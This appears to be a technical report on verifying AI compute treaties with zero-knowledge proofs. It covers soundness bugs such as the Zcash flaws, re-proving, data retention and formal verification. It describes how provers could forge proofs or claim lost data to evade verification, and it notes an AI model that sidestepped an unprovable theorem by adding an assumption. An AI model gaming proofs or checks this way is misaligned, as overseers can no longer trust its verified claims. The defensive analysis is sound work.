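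The average still overstates the channels' effectiveness, because the prover knows whether it has the flaw. A prover that has it faces no risk from these channels. Under the earlier assumptions (G = 1 and L = 4), a soundness bug is worth nothing to a prover that faces a 36 percent chance of detection by other means, but it is worth the full gain from the violation to a prover that can silence both channels and faces no others.

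Two channels can also catch the same violations without sharing a flaw. If two sensors both respond only to violations that use a lot of extra power, they may catch the same 20 percent of violations, in which case the second sensor doesn't improve detection.

A verifier can identify the checks that could still reveal a bug or its use by assuming that its software accepts everything. Whether a network tap is one of them depends on what reads its records. In the 2026 training design, a circuit inside the proof compares the tap's hashes with the developer's records, so a prover that can forge proofs can also forge the match. In Cankaya's plan, the trusted clusters check the hashes directly, so an unsound proof system doesn't affect the result.

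Recomputation can also fail to reveal a bug. Trail of Bits exploited a flaw in Google's checking program to forge its quantum computing result. Anyone who had rerun the same compiled program on the same input, even on a trustworthy computer, would have seen the same false count of zero operations. To catch this kind of bug, the verifier needs a second program that counts the operations differently.

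The same danger exists inside the sealed room. Cankaya warns that the cross-checks there depend on the clusters not sharing vulnerabilities. If all three clusters used the same popular library to reassemble network packets, one malicious packet might give an attacker control of all of them.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence all become less effective if the prover tells only a few loyal people about the violation. A verifier that multiplied these methods' separate chances of failure would therefore overestimate its chance of detecting the violation.

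### Assurance and disclosure

Independent evidence usually requires the prover to reveal more. The article in War on the Rocks applies an argument by the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that lets one state check another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building.

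Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may also learn trade secrets. An AI cluster is large and visible like a silo, but the same machines may serve customers, researchers, spies and the military.

Even narrow data can reveal a lot when combined. According to War on the Rocks, a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could compare this data with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, and could also store it to analyse years later with better AI.

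Doubt about the proofs would increase this burden, because if a bug were discovered, the verifier would want other evidence from every prover, including the honest ones. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that begins with a request for clarification and a closer investigation. The steps can go as far as letting the verifier read the prover's code, or shutting down the prover's clusters while the investigation continues.

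Recomputation in a sealed room is the best available reply to this argument. The verifier can test the real data, but only hashes and a short verdict leave the site. The prover keeps the data, so a rival that stores the hashes for ten years has little for a future AI system to analyse. The verifier can still have the old records checked again with better software. The prover can also see every signal that leaves. This meets much of the demand in War on the Rocks that an inspected state be able to confirm what the other side collected and kept.

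Some drawbacks remain. The number of hashes could show how busy a site is, unless the parties agree to hide it with dummy traffic. The verifier's equipment in the room works directly on model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from it could matter. A malicious device can leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault. Putting a room in every data centre creates more places to guard, while sharing one room among several centres requires sending secret data to it. Even if the prover's data stay hidden, a rival's equipment and inspectors would be inside its most valuable buildings.

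## What to do with past proofs once a bug is known

Correcting the software stops new forgeries. As with Orchard, though, adding the missing equation doesn't reveal whether the witness behind a proof the verifier has already accepted was true or false.

Every proof made for the old circuit fails under the corrected circuit's new verifying key, whether or not the prover was honest, so the failure is not evidence against the prover.

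In the earlier example, accepted proofs lowered the chance of a violation from 20 percent to 1.2 percent. An audit then found a bug, which raised it to 11 percent. The verifier has lost much of its assurance, but eight out of nine developers in this position still complied and need a way to show it.

### Repairs that need little old data

The training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has no procedure for a bug discovered after a run. The methods below are inferences from how its parts work, and nobody has tried them at this scale.

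Sometimes the verifier can detect cheating from the old proofs alone. Suppose its software didn't compare the program fingerprint in each proof with the approved one. Proofs from honest provers all carry the approved fingerprint, so the verifier can run the corrected software on its archive to find any proof with a different fingerprint.

A bug in recursion may also be easy to deal with. If the bug is only in the circuit that folds many proofs into one, a developer that kept the original inner proofs can feed them into a corrected circuit.

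If the bug was in the compute counter, the developer can prove a corrected total from the training specification and the number of steps, without any stored weights. The developer's earlier proofs that the real run matched the specification may still be sound.

### Re-proving a training step

A fault in a circuit that checks the training itself, such as the one for floating-point multiplication, requires more work:

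1. The verifier lists the claims that relied on the faulty circuit.
2. Both sides confirm that the old commitments still bind the developer to its data.
3. The developer proves, with corrected software, that it still has data matching those commitments.
4. It loads the old weights and repeats the training step to recreate the intermediate values.
5. It proves the step under the corrected circuit, with the old fingerprints as public inputs.

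A commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two sets of data with the same hash, and that doesn't depend on the circuits. Even a bug in the circuit that opens commitments leaves the published hashes intact, and the corrected circuit would reject any false data that the old one accepted.

If the hash function is weak, re-proving doesn't help, because the developer could produce new data that matches an old hash. The design uses Poseidon to hash the developer's records and SHA-256 to hash the network tap's. If Poseidon were broken, only the tap's hashes of traffic between machines would still be reliable.

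The toy treaty has a limit of 50 units. A developer that really stopped at 45 can prove that total again under the corrected circuit, but one that used 55 and got a total of 46 accepted can't. The second developer also can't substitute a specification that uses fewer units, because it published the fingerprint before training.

The auditor can reuse the same sample of steps because the developer froze its records before it learned which steps were in the sample. The auditor needs a new sample only if the developer could have predicted the old one, for example because the random number generator had a back door.

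### Why a rolling window is too short

To repeat a step, the developer needs the weights as they were at that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes. Their design keeps snapshots from only the latest 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes and cost around $50,000 a year.

A window that holds data from only the last 100 steps covers 0.1 percent of a 100,000-step run. Data from step 101 overwrite data from step 1, and so on, so if someone finds a bug after the run, the developer can repeat only the last 100 steps. All the fingerprints remain on the public chain, but the auditor's signature on the chain doesn't guarantee that the data behind them still exist.

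The design has a variant for developers that delete as they go. The auditor commits to a separate random seed for each window and reveals it when the window closes. The developer must then prove the sampled steps before deleting anything. This protects the auditor against a developer that deletes too early, but not against unsound software, because the developer may delete once its proofs are accepted. Even "full retention", as the paper's glossary defines it, lasts only until the sampled proofs are accepted or rejected.

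Keeping the weights from every step would take 81 petabytes, a thousand times as much as the window. At the same price per terabyte, storing them would cost $50 million a year, half the cost of the $100 million training run. Slower archive storage should be cheaper.

The alternative is deterministic replay, in which the developer saves occasional checkpoints and recalculates the steps between them bit for bit. For each checkpoint, the developer must save the weights, the state of the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the position in the dataset, the random seeds and the exact order in which the chips added their numbers. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. If each takes four bytes, a checkpoint grows to about 4 terabytes.

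The table gives rough estimates for re-proving 1,000 randomly sampled steps, using the design's storage price and $1,000 of computing per training step.

| What the developer keeps | Storage | Storage cost per year | Cost of repeating the training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 0.4 petabytes | $250,000 | $90 million |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 4 petabytes | $2.5 million | $37 million |
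| A checkpoint every 10 steps | 40 petabytes | $25 million | $5 million |
| Only the 1,000 sampled steps | 4 petabytes | $2.5 million | $1 million |

Widely spaced checkpoints take little storage, but the developer would have to repeat most of the run to reach all the samples. Keeping only the sampled steps is the best tradeoff. It fits the windowed variant well, because the developer learns at the end of each window which steps to save. But if the old sample turns out to have been predictable, the data for the other steps will be gone.

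Silent hardware errors also cause problems for replay. A correct recalculation won't reproduce an error that changed the weights, so every later fingerprint fails to match until the next checkpoint. Such a run is expected to have 100 to 1,000 errors. If every error altered the weights, between 10 and 63 percent of the 100-step intervals would contain at least one, and an honest developer could fail many checks. With saved samples, only the steps that contained an error fail, and the first audit should already have flagged those.

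The original chips may be gone by the time anyone needs to replay a computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that replay doesn't require identical hardware if the developer has recorded the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the work and the batch sizes. Its author, Cankaya, has emulated a 4-billion-parameter model's arithmetic in software, though only for inference and without optimizing for speed.

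If inspectors recheck old records with newer software, as the *System Overview* plans, a cheater has to fool programs that nobody has written yet. Inspectors may need records that go back years, since Orchard's circuit was faulty for four, but keeping complete records that long is unusual. A US government rule that Cankaya cites required civilian agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours, even at its strictest level, and the government withdrew the rule in May 2026.

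### "The data are lost"

A cheater can't prove its false claim under sound software, so it submits no proof, but neither does an honest developer whose disks failed. Asking for the data first, as in step 3 above, helps a little, because a developer that shows it has the data and then can't prove the claim has to explain why. To avoid this, a cheater would say at step 3 that its data are lost.

How suspicious that is depends on how often honest developers lose data. Take the 900 developers whose proofs passed in the earlier example when half of all violators held a bug. Of these, 800 complied and 100 cheated. Suppose all 100 cheaters claim a loss, and so does a fraction ℓ of the honest ones:

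$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{data lost}) = \frac{100}{100 + 800\,\ell}$$

| Honest developers that lose their data | Chance that a developer claiming a loss cheated |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 93% |

A claim of loss is not evidence of a violation if developers didn't have to keep anything, but it is strong evidence if careful storage was compulsory and losses are rare. Even then, a verifier that punished every loss as a violation would punish eight honest developers along with the 100 cheaters.

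Regular spot checks could make it harder for a developer to pass off deliberate deletion of records as an accident. Cankaya describes challenges that test whether a machine holds the data its owner claims, by asking for random pieces within a short time. Archives could be tested the same way. If a developer had deleted 1 percent of its records, 300 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of detecting this. A cheater can pass such tests by keeping its false records, but it then has to lose them all between its last successful test and the announcement of the bug.

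### The Zcash flaw of 2018

Zcash had another soundness bug before Orchard, and its developers repaired that one in secret. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, was preparing a conference talk when he noticed a mistake in a 2014 paper that the network's proofs relied on. Electric Coin Company (2019) describes in detail what followed.

The paper's procedure for generating the public parameters produced extra values that honest provers never used. A cheater could use them to get past a consistency check and, as OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019) describes, turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. The cheater could then create unlimited counterfeit money inside the shielded pool.

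The software that users downloaded left out the extra values, but they appeared in the public transcript of the ceremony in which several people had jointly generated the parameters. The company took the transcript offline and said it had been deleted by accident.

Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe, who confirmed the flaw, and the two told the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox. Nathan Wilcox, the chief technology officer, was the fourth person to know. Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe proposed hiding the fix in Sapling, an upgrade already planned for later that year, and the group chose his plan.

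| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 | Gabizon finds the flaw | 0 |
| 28 October 2018 | Sapling removes it | 241 |
| 13 November 2018 | The company warns two other projects | 257 |
| 5 February 2019 | The company tells the public | 341 |

Sapling was good cover because it replaced the entire proof system and was faster and more secure. Anyone comparing the old and new code would have found hundreds of differences unrelated to the flaw. The company's other engineers didn't know why the change was urgent. Two of its cryptographers learned of the flaw only a week before the public did.

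The company told the other projects, Horizen and Komodo, about the danger and the fix but not how the flaw worked, and gave them at most 90 days before publication. It calculated that telling these two would protect more than two thirds of the money at risk. Other projects received no warning. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reported that one of them, Bitcoin Private, apparently still had the flaw on the day the details came out.

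Electric Coin Company believed that nobody had used the flaw. Few people had the skill to find it, and experts had missed it for years, including a Microsoft researcher who found a different mistake in the same paper in 2015. The pool's public balance showed no shortfall, and a search for the traces an attack might leave found none. But the company conceded to Hackett that it could not be certain. Removing the transcript in 2018 did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and a foreign intelligence service might have kept one.

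### Can a treaty body keep a repair secret?

Four colleagues could keep the bug secret because none of them gained from a forgery and nobody else had to approve the upgrade. Under a treaty, both sides have to approve new verifier software, and each side's experts also work for a prover. Any expert who learns about the bug could tell a government that wants to exploit it.

The prover also has to install most repairs, because it uses the circuit to make its proofs. If the verifier still accepts proofs under the old version, a state can learn from the patch how to cheat, as an attacker could have with Orchard. A complete replacement like Sapling would hide the change better, but the parties would need months to check it, and the new code could introduce new bugs.

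An inspectorate could keep some repairs secret. If the bug is a missing check that honest proofs would pass anyway, the inspectorate could add the check only to its own copy of the verifier software. A cheater that tested its forgeries on the public version would then submit one that the private version rejects, and the inspectorate would catch a violator. This suits an audit better than a treaty, where hidden software would make an honest state suspect the other side of inventing failures.

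| Response | Can a cheater forge new proofs during the repair? | What provers learn at the start | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze first | No, because the verifier accepts none | That a bug exists | Honest provers can start saving it |
| Silent repair | Yes, if it knows the bug | Nothing, if the cover holds | Provers go on deleting it |
| Immediate disclosure | Yes, until the verifier stops accepting proofs | How to forge | Honest provers can start saving it |

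The secret 2018 repair left the network vulnerable for 241 days, compared with about three for Orchard's freeze. In AI verification, a silence that long would also destroy evidence, because every honest developer that keeps data only for a rolling window would go on deleting what it needed to clear itself. Ordering all developers to stop deleting would save the data but reveal that something was wrong, unless the treaty body also issued such orders at random times when it knew of no bug.

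Immediate disclosure is fair to everyone who relies on the software, and it lets outside experts help with the repair. But it shows provers that had not found the bug how to exploit it. The best default for a treaty is to freeze first and publish the details once corrected software is in use. A freeze still warns a cheater to destroy its records, and it doesn't stop training, so the verifier has to rely on taps, meters and recomputation while the freeze lasts.

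### Rules to agree in advance

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Hackett that no standard procedure exists for recovering from such a discovery and coordinating the release of its details. Parties to a treaty would have to negotiate a procedure just as they began to suspect each other. The rules below are inferences from the training design and the Zcash cases, not terms from an existing agreement.

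**Suspending reliance.** The verifier should stop relying on the affected claims as soon as someone demonstrates the bug, and keep relying on the rest. The finder could demonstrate it by getting a proof of a harmless, plainly false statement accepted, such as 2 + 2 = 5. If the bug is a missing constraint, the proof's zero-knowledge property would help hide the method, so both sides could be sure the bug was real without learning how to use it. Requiring this demonstration would prevent a state from inventing bugs as an excuse for intrusive inspections.

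An order to preserve all old data should take effect at the same moment. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how long provers must keep data when no such order is in force. A five-year requirement would have covered the Orchard bug, but the secret exploits in RAND's collection lasted 6.9 years on average.

The deadline for re-proving should be counted from the day both sides accept the corrected software. The mix of challenges that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price at $326,000 would take about a week to prove on 1,024 GPUs, at 20 seconds for each small challenge and seven hours for each full step. Thirty days would be reasonable for one run with saved samples, but a developer that had to replay from checkpoints would need longer. A year would give a cheater time to look for another bug in the corrected software.

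The burden of re-proving the claim should fall on the prover, because only the prover has the data. If it doesn't re-prove the claim, the verifier should treat the claim as unproven rather than false. An accusation of cheating should require independent evidence. The training design is stricter and rejects any missing record or failed replay, with no second sample. That is reasonable during a run, when the developer knows the deadline, but years later it is fair only if the agreement required the developer to keep the data that long.

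Losing data during the required period should carry its own penalty, or every cheater will report a loss. If a violation gains a prover G, and the bug has a chance b of coming to light while the rule applies, the penalty P deters a cheater that faces no other risk only if

$$b\,P > G$$

If the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. Honest developers that lose data would face the same penalty, so a high one is tolerable only if storage is reliable and the verifier can reduce the penalty when other records support the developer's account.

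The response to a bug should protect honest developers. The announcement should state that a suspension is not an accusation. A shared fund could pay for the new proofs, since the developer didn't cause the bug. Developers should be able to repeat a calculation that fails because of a hardware fault, and the verifier shouldn't count errors from the first audit against them again. If the original chips no longer exist, the developer could offer to have the computation rerun in a sealed room instead. Re-proving should reveal no more than the first proof did.

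A prover should face no penalty for deleting its records after the agreed storage period, even if someone finds a bug the following week. The verifier would then have to accept that nobody can confirm or refute the old claim.

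## Designing verification that can survive an unsound proof system

Re-proving corrects the record after someone finds a bug. Before then, the parties can try to make a usable bug less likely, or set up their checks so that one bug isn't enough to get a false claim accepted.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Tests try some witnesses, while a soundness theorem for a circuit covers all of them:

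$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } w: \quad C(x,w) \Rightarrow S(x,w)$$

Here x is the public claim, w is the witness, C means all the circuit's constraints hold, and S is the *specification*, a statement of what an accepted claim should mean. Programmers write the theorem and its proof in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step.

For the Orchard circuit, S would include the rule that the base in the multiplication is the note's own. A forger's witness satisfied the faulty circuit but broke this rule, so the theorem was false, and anyone trying to prove it would have got stuck at the missing constraint. Attempts at proof do find bugs this way. Veridise's *ZKsync Airbender Security* describes an examination of another zkVM, in which a formal tool verified 21 of 26 circuits. The work also included fuzzing and exposed three critical soundness bugs,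 which the developers have fixed.

Zcash's developers applied the method to Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard. A group called Project Tachyon wrote the Lean proof for Ironwood, which contains more than 2,700 theorems. Three weeks before the pool opened, The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reported that Zooko Wilcox expected a proof that there were "no undetectable counterfeiting bugs". The developers also said AI had cut such work from years to weeks.

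Wilcox's claim covers counterfeiting but not the privacy of payments, and a proof about the new circuit can't show whether anyone exploited the old one. The claim also depends on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. According to the Zcash Foundation's documentation, Ironwood's protocol would not withstand a quantum attack on its elliptic curves, although owners could later recover their notes into a new protocol.

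Another assumption is that the proof system used with the circuit is sound. zkSecurity (2025) found a bug in Halo2, Orchard's proof system, that broke soundness for certain unusual circuits. The firm knew of no affected circuit in production, but a theorem about constraints alone would not have ruled out the bug.

An earlier formal proof shows how a theorem can fail to apply to the software in use. In June 2026, two consultants from zkSecurity spent a week auditing Orchard for the Tachyon Foundation. They translated the whole payment circuit into Lean by hand, with help from AI, and proved that version sound with one extra assumption about the size of an elliptic curve. But no program checked that the translation matched the Rust code that Zcash runs, and zkSecurity acknowledged that it might have proved a different circuit sound.

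The translation did hide one bug. A hash circuit in Orchard's library let a prover return the wrong result for an empty message, which made the required theorem impossible to prove. The AI model avoided this problem by requiring every message to have at least one piece. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so its payments were safe, but another project using the same library might not have been.

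zkSecurity and the Tachyon Foundation then began work on checking mechanically that the Lean circuit matches the real one. zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* also lists a project of September 2026 called "Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification". A treaty body would need similar tests, because a proof of soundness is itself a piece of work that can contain mistakes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

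Suppose the specification for the toy treaty contains only the faulty counter's two rules. Lean will accept a proof that the circuit meets this specification, and the developer can still declare 1 unit for a step that used 10. Neither the circuit nor the specification requires the declared amount to match the amount used, so comparing them can't reveal the omission.

People have to find such omissions by reading the specification and asking what a cheater could do while obeying it. For a compute limit, for example, they would have to decide whether steps repeated after a crash count toward the total. If the specification leaves out repeated steps by accident, a perfect proof will confirm that the circuit leaves them out too.

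An assumption can also undermine a proof. *Formal verification of the Intmax protocol in Lean*, which covers a blockchain protocol, includes an axiom that treats anything computationally infeasible as false. But a hash function maps unlimited inputs to a limited number of outputs, so some inputs must share a hash even if nobody can find them. The axiom denies this, and the resulting contradiction lets someone prove anything, including that a broken system is sound. The developers acknowledge the inconsistency and restrict how their proofs use the axiom.

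*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by the developer oxarbitrage, describes theorems in six Lean repositories, all checked by Lean's kernel. They were online by early May 2026, while Orchard's flaw was still live. A treaty partner who heard that experts had "formally verified" a system would need to ask which statement they proved and which code it covers.

### From the theorem to the running program

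Even a correct circuit needs a sound protocol and verifier software that follows it. Different teams have proved different parts of this for different systems.

The Ethereum Foundation describes a proof that the zkVM SP1's constraints for certain processor instructions imply correct execution. This proof would not have stopped Trail of Bits from forging Google's quantum result, because SP1 executed Google's faulty checking program correctly. The proof also doesn't show that every correct execution satisfies the constraints, but a gap there would prevent honest provers from proving some correct executions rather than help cheaters.

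Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) describes a proof that the verifier software of ZKsync, a blockchain system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took the team about two and a half months. They left the soundness of the specified protocol for later, and written proofs existed only for a simplified version of the protocol.

FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving which model wrote a reply, has two verifiers. According to Help Net Security, a slow one written in Lean serves as the reference, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A fast one written in C++ handles routine checks. The two agreed on every test proof, which is useful evidence against ordinary mistakes. But a forger would look for a proof on which they disagree, and the test proofs may not include one.

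Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol written in Lean and the running code may not all describe the same system. People have to compare them by reading the Lean statements, and the team provides a visual tool to help. The prover program has no formal proof. Soundness doesn't require one, because the verifier must reject false claims whatever program produced them, but a fault in the prover could still leak secrets.

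An inspectorate could use the Lean verifier to guard against bugs in the C++ verifier. It could run both on a few important claims and recheck a random 5 percent of routine replies with the Lean verifier. A provider that used a C++ verifier bug to forge proofs for 20 of those replies would have a 64 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^20). If the mistake were in the specification, both verifiers would accept the forgeries.

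A guarantee can also stop holding when programmers change the code. StarkWare, which worked on FlashProve, uses a proof system called stwo for a blockchain that held about $400 million in July 2026. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes a soundness bug that programmers introduced in June while reorganising the code. The system had already passed an audit, and StarkWare had verified some of its circuits in Lean and promoted its formal verification in March.

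The new code left one of the prover's claimed sums out of the hash that produces the challenges, the same kind of omission that OtterSec had found in six other systems. The reorganisation had also removed a length check that the earlier audit relied on. An AI auditor built by Sun's company, Axiom, forged a proof of an incorrect multiplication, and both of stwo's verifiers accepted it. StarkWare fixed the bug soon after Axiom reported it. Sun at first wrongly said that the earlier audit had missed the bug, and he corrected this after zkSecurity objected.

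Treaty partners could require the software's maintainers to rebuild every affected proof before each release. This works only if the Lean model of the software is derived from its real code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that convert Rust programs into Lean, after which AI systems write the proofs. The Lean kernel checks those proofs, so a mistake by the AI can't make it accept an invalid one, but it can still accept a valid proof of a statement that is too weak. Axiom also derives its Lean models from production code and checks that AI provers have not gamed the theorem.

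### Two proof systems

A verifier could require two proofs of every claim, each from a proof system built by a different team. If a violator has a 5 percent chance of knowing of a usable bug in each system, and these chances are independent, its chance of being able to forge both proofs is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. In the earlier example, this would lower the chance of a violation after accepted proofs from 1.2 percent to about 0.06 percent.

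Shared parts quickly reduce this advantage. Let s be the chance that the prover holds a bug in something both systems use, and let u be its chance of holding a separate bug in each one. Then

$$P(\text{both forgeable}) = s + (1-s)\,u^2$$

If each system still has a total risk of 5 percent, the results are:

| Risk from shared parts | Chance that both proofs are forgeable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
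| 1% | 1.2% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

When only a fifth of each system's risk comes from shared parts, that fifth already accounts for most of the remaining danger.

The Halo2 bug was in both Zcash's main version and a copy that another group maintained. The stwo bug was in two verifiers written in different languages. Even teams that share no code can make the same mistake, as the six in OtterSec's report did. Programmers who ask the same AI model for help might also make the same errors.

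Differences in the provers' abilities also matter. Suppose half of all violators have no chance of finding a bug, and the other half have a 10 percent chance in each system. The average is still 5 percent per system, but the chance that a violator finds bugs in both is 0.5 percent, twice what it would be if the risks were independent.

For AI training, a second zkVM would not be enough if both ran the same checking program, because a flaw like the one in Google's program would let false claims pass both. Two teams would have to write separate checkers and floating-point circuits from the treaty's text, and preferably from separately written formal specifications. Both systems would still use the same original commitments, so a broken hash function could defeat both.

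A second set of proofs for a mix of challenges would add only about a third of a percent to the cost of training, at the prices in the training design. Building and maintaining the second system would probably be the greater burden, since each type of GPU needs its own circuits. Honest developers would also fail more often. If each system independently rejected 1 percent of honest claims, nearly 2 percent of those claims would fail at least one check.

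The verifier must require both proofs even when one system is out of service. If it accepts either proof alone, a cheater needs only one bug, and the cheater's chance of having one rises to 9.75 percent.

### Choosing the check at the last moment

An arrangement that takes fewer resources is to keep two proof systems ready and pick one at random after the developer has committed to its records. A developer that can exploit a bug in only one system would have an even chance of being assigned the other, where it can't forge a proof.

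If every violator tried its luck, this would not improve the average result. The chance of holding both bugs is 0.25 percent, and the chance of holding exactly one is 9.5 percent. Half of the latter group would get through, which gives

$$0.25\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.5\% = 5\%$$

This is the same as with one system, but a violator with one bug now faces a 50 percent risk of failure, well above the 20 percent that was enough to deter it in the earlier example. Only the 0.25 percent with both bugs could still cheat without risk of the proofs exposing them. Random choice therefore gives much of the deterrent effect of two proofs while the developer makes only one.

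The developer must not learn the choice of proof system before training, because it could then wait for a run that used the system it could fool. The verifier also has to treat a missing proof as a failed check. If a developer could blame a crash and ask for one new draw, its chance of success with one bug would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

The late random seed in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stops a developer from placing its violation where nobody will look, but it does not protect against a bug that can be exploited at every step.

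The verifier could also supply the random challenges in the proof protocol, instead of having the prover derive them from a hash. If the verifier sent them only after receiving every value from the prover, the omissions in stwo and OtterSec's six systems would no longer let a cheater choose a value to suit the challenge. Such a proof needs a live exchange, though, and its record convinces outsiders only if they trust that the challenges were random. Two treaty partners could generate the challenges by each committing to a secret number, then revealing and adding the numbers, with safeguards against one side refusing to reveal.

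None of this helps against an under-constrained circuit. A forged Orchard proof would have passed any challenge, no matter how late the verifier chose it.

### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston describe a zero-knowledge test for cases where the inspected state is the adversary. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead of a certain type but is not allowed to see its design.

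The host state sends neutrons through the object and onto a set of detectors. The pattern would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. With made-up numbers, it looks like this:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Added by a real warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Total for a real warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
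| Added by a fake | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Total for the fake | 110 | 90 | 100 |

For a real warhead, the inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the pattern. Measured counts vary at random, so the host adds the right amount of random variation to the starting counts. The variation in the totals then looks the same for any design.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors with 60, 40 and 50, which would make the fake produce a total of 100 everywhere. To prevent this, the host must load two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with a reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host prepared one set for the reference warhead and the other for the fake, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. Over five rounds with new detectors, its chance of escaping every time is 1 in 32.

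Glaser and colleagues proposed detectors that work without electronics, which leaves fewer ways to hide a back door or leak a secret. AI verification can't be this simple, because a training proof involves trillions of constraints and complicated software. Having the inspector make a random choice late in the process is easier to adopt.

The warhead test shows only that two objects match, so if the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass. The inspector therefore needs a trustworthy reference, such as a warhead taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses. FlashProve likewise needs a trustworthy fingerprint of the approved model. A treaty claim about compute is harder to check, because an inspector can measure a warhead again but has only records of a finished training run.

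### Who controls the verifier software

The inspected party should not be able to change the software that checks its proofs. In an audit, the auditor can choose and run that software. Under a treaty, each side will want to run its own copy and will worry about what the other side's programmers have contributed to the code.

Both sides could write a common version together and approve every change. Each can then search for planted weaknesses, though a programmer who finds one may prefer to keep it secret. Publishing the code lets outsiders search as well.

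Both sides also need to know that the program they run came from the code they approved. With a *reproducible build*, each side compiles the same source on its own computers and gets a bit-for-bit identical program, which they can confirm by comparing fingerprints. They should do the same with the verifying key, which the software derives from the circuit. Comparing fingerprints would expose a program that someone had secretly altered after compilation, but not a missing constraint in the approved source or a back door in a compiler that both sides used.

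Each side could also write a second verifier and keep its code private. A prover can't study or tamper with it, so an implementation bug in the common verifier would be riskier to exploit. But if the private verifier rejected a proof that the common one accepted, the prover could accuse its rival of inventing the failure. The parties would need to agree on a reference, such as a verifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and a way to examine disputed proofs together.

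*The Ouroboros of ZK* (Firsov and Livshits) argues that formally verifying the verifier would let people accept proofs from untrusted parties. This ability is a basic requirement for an AI treaty because every prover is under suspicion.

### Three positions on the place of proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose making proofs the core of a verification regime, with a network tap to tie the proofs to real events. Their best argument is that rivals could accept the same mathematics even if they trusted none of the same chip makers. They estimate that special verification chips would take years longer to develop than their own design and would depend on a few companies. They also argue that the method must exist before negotiations begin, because agreements without verification have a poor record. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no verification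 regime.

Proofs could also be routine. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. A state reluctant to accuse a rival might find it easier to rely on proofs that every party submits on schedule.

A second position treats proofs as one layer among several. It fits the framework of Baker and colleagues, whose six layers work without proofs. On this view, proofs don't have to be perfect if other evidence is good enough that a cheater would gain nothing by exploiting a bug. The regime could then survive the discovery of a bug without losing all its assurance at once. This depends on the other layers working and not sharing the same weaknesses.

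Cankaya's plan begins with recomputation in a sealed room and leaves proofs for later. Recomputation can run the recorded work without translating every operation into constraints, and inspectors can repeat it if they find a mistake in their software. The case for using it to check training claims is strong, because proofs of a large training run exist only as a design. But a state may refuse to let the verifier's equipment handle its model's weights, even if both sides guard the room carefully.

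| Position | Failure that would do most damage | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs as the core | A bug in software or a specification on which every claim depends | A full soundness proof tied to the running code, and years of searches with successive AI models that find no serious bug |
| Proofs as one layer | A weakness that disables several layers together | Trials in which other layers catch cheaters who can forge every proof |
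| Recomputation first | A leak from the room, or a fault shared by its computer clusters | A working room that checks real training records and withstands attacks by both sides' experts |

Red-team exercises could test the second and third positions together. Organisers would give a red team a working soundness bug and ask it to carry out a forbidden training run at a cooperating data centre. The inspectors would know that exercises take place, but not when or where. If they caught the run in most exercises, the proof system's soundness would matter much less. If they missed it, a treaty that relied on the other layers would be as vulnerable to soundness bugs as one that relied on proofs alone.

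The positions could also be combined, with a developer proving every claim and inspectors recomputing a random sample of the proved work in the sealed room. A mismatch would reveal a possible bug or violation. A random sample could easily miss a single false claim, so inspectors should always recompute the few claims that could hide a large violation, such as the final compute total.

For now, recomputation is the better starting point for training, if states will accept the room. Proofs are closer to practical use for inference, where FlashProve already runs on a large model. However, FlashProve's verifiers still need the comparison between specification and code that Anthropic recommends. An inspectorate that later adopted proofs for training could keep the room open for random checks, at least until the proof system had withstood several new generations of bug-finding AI.
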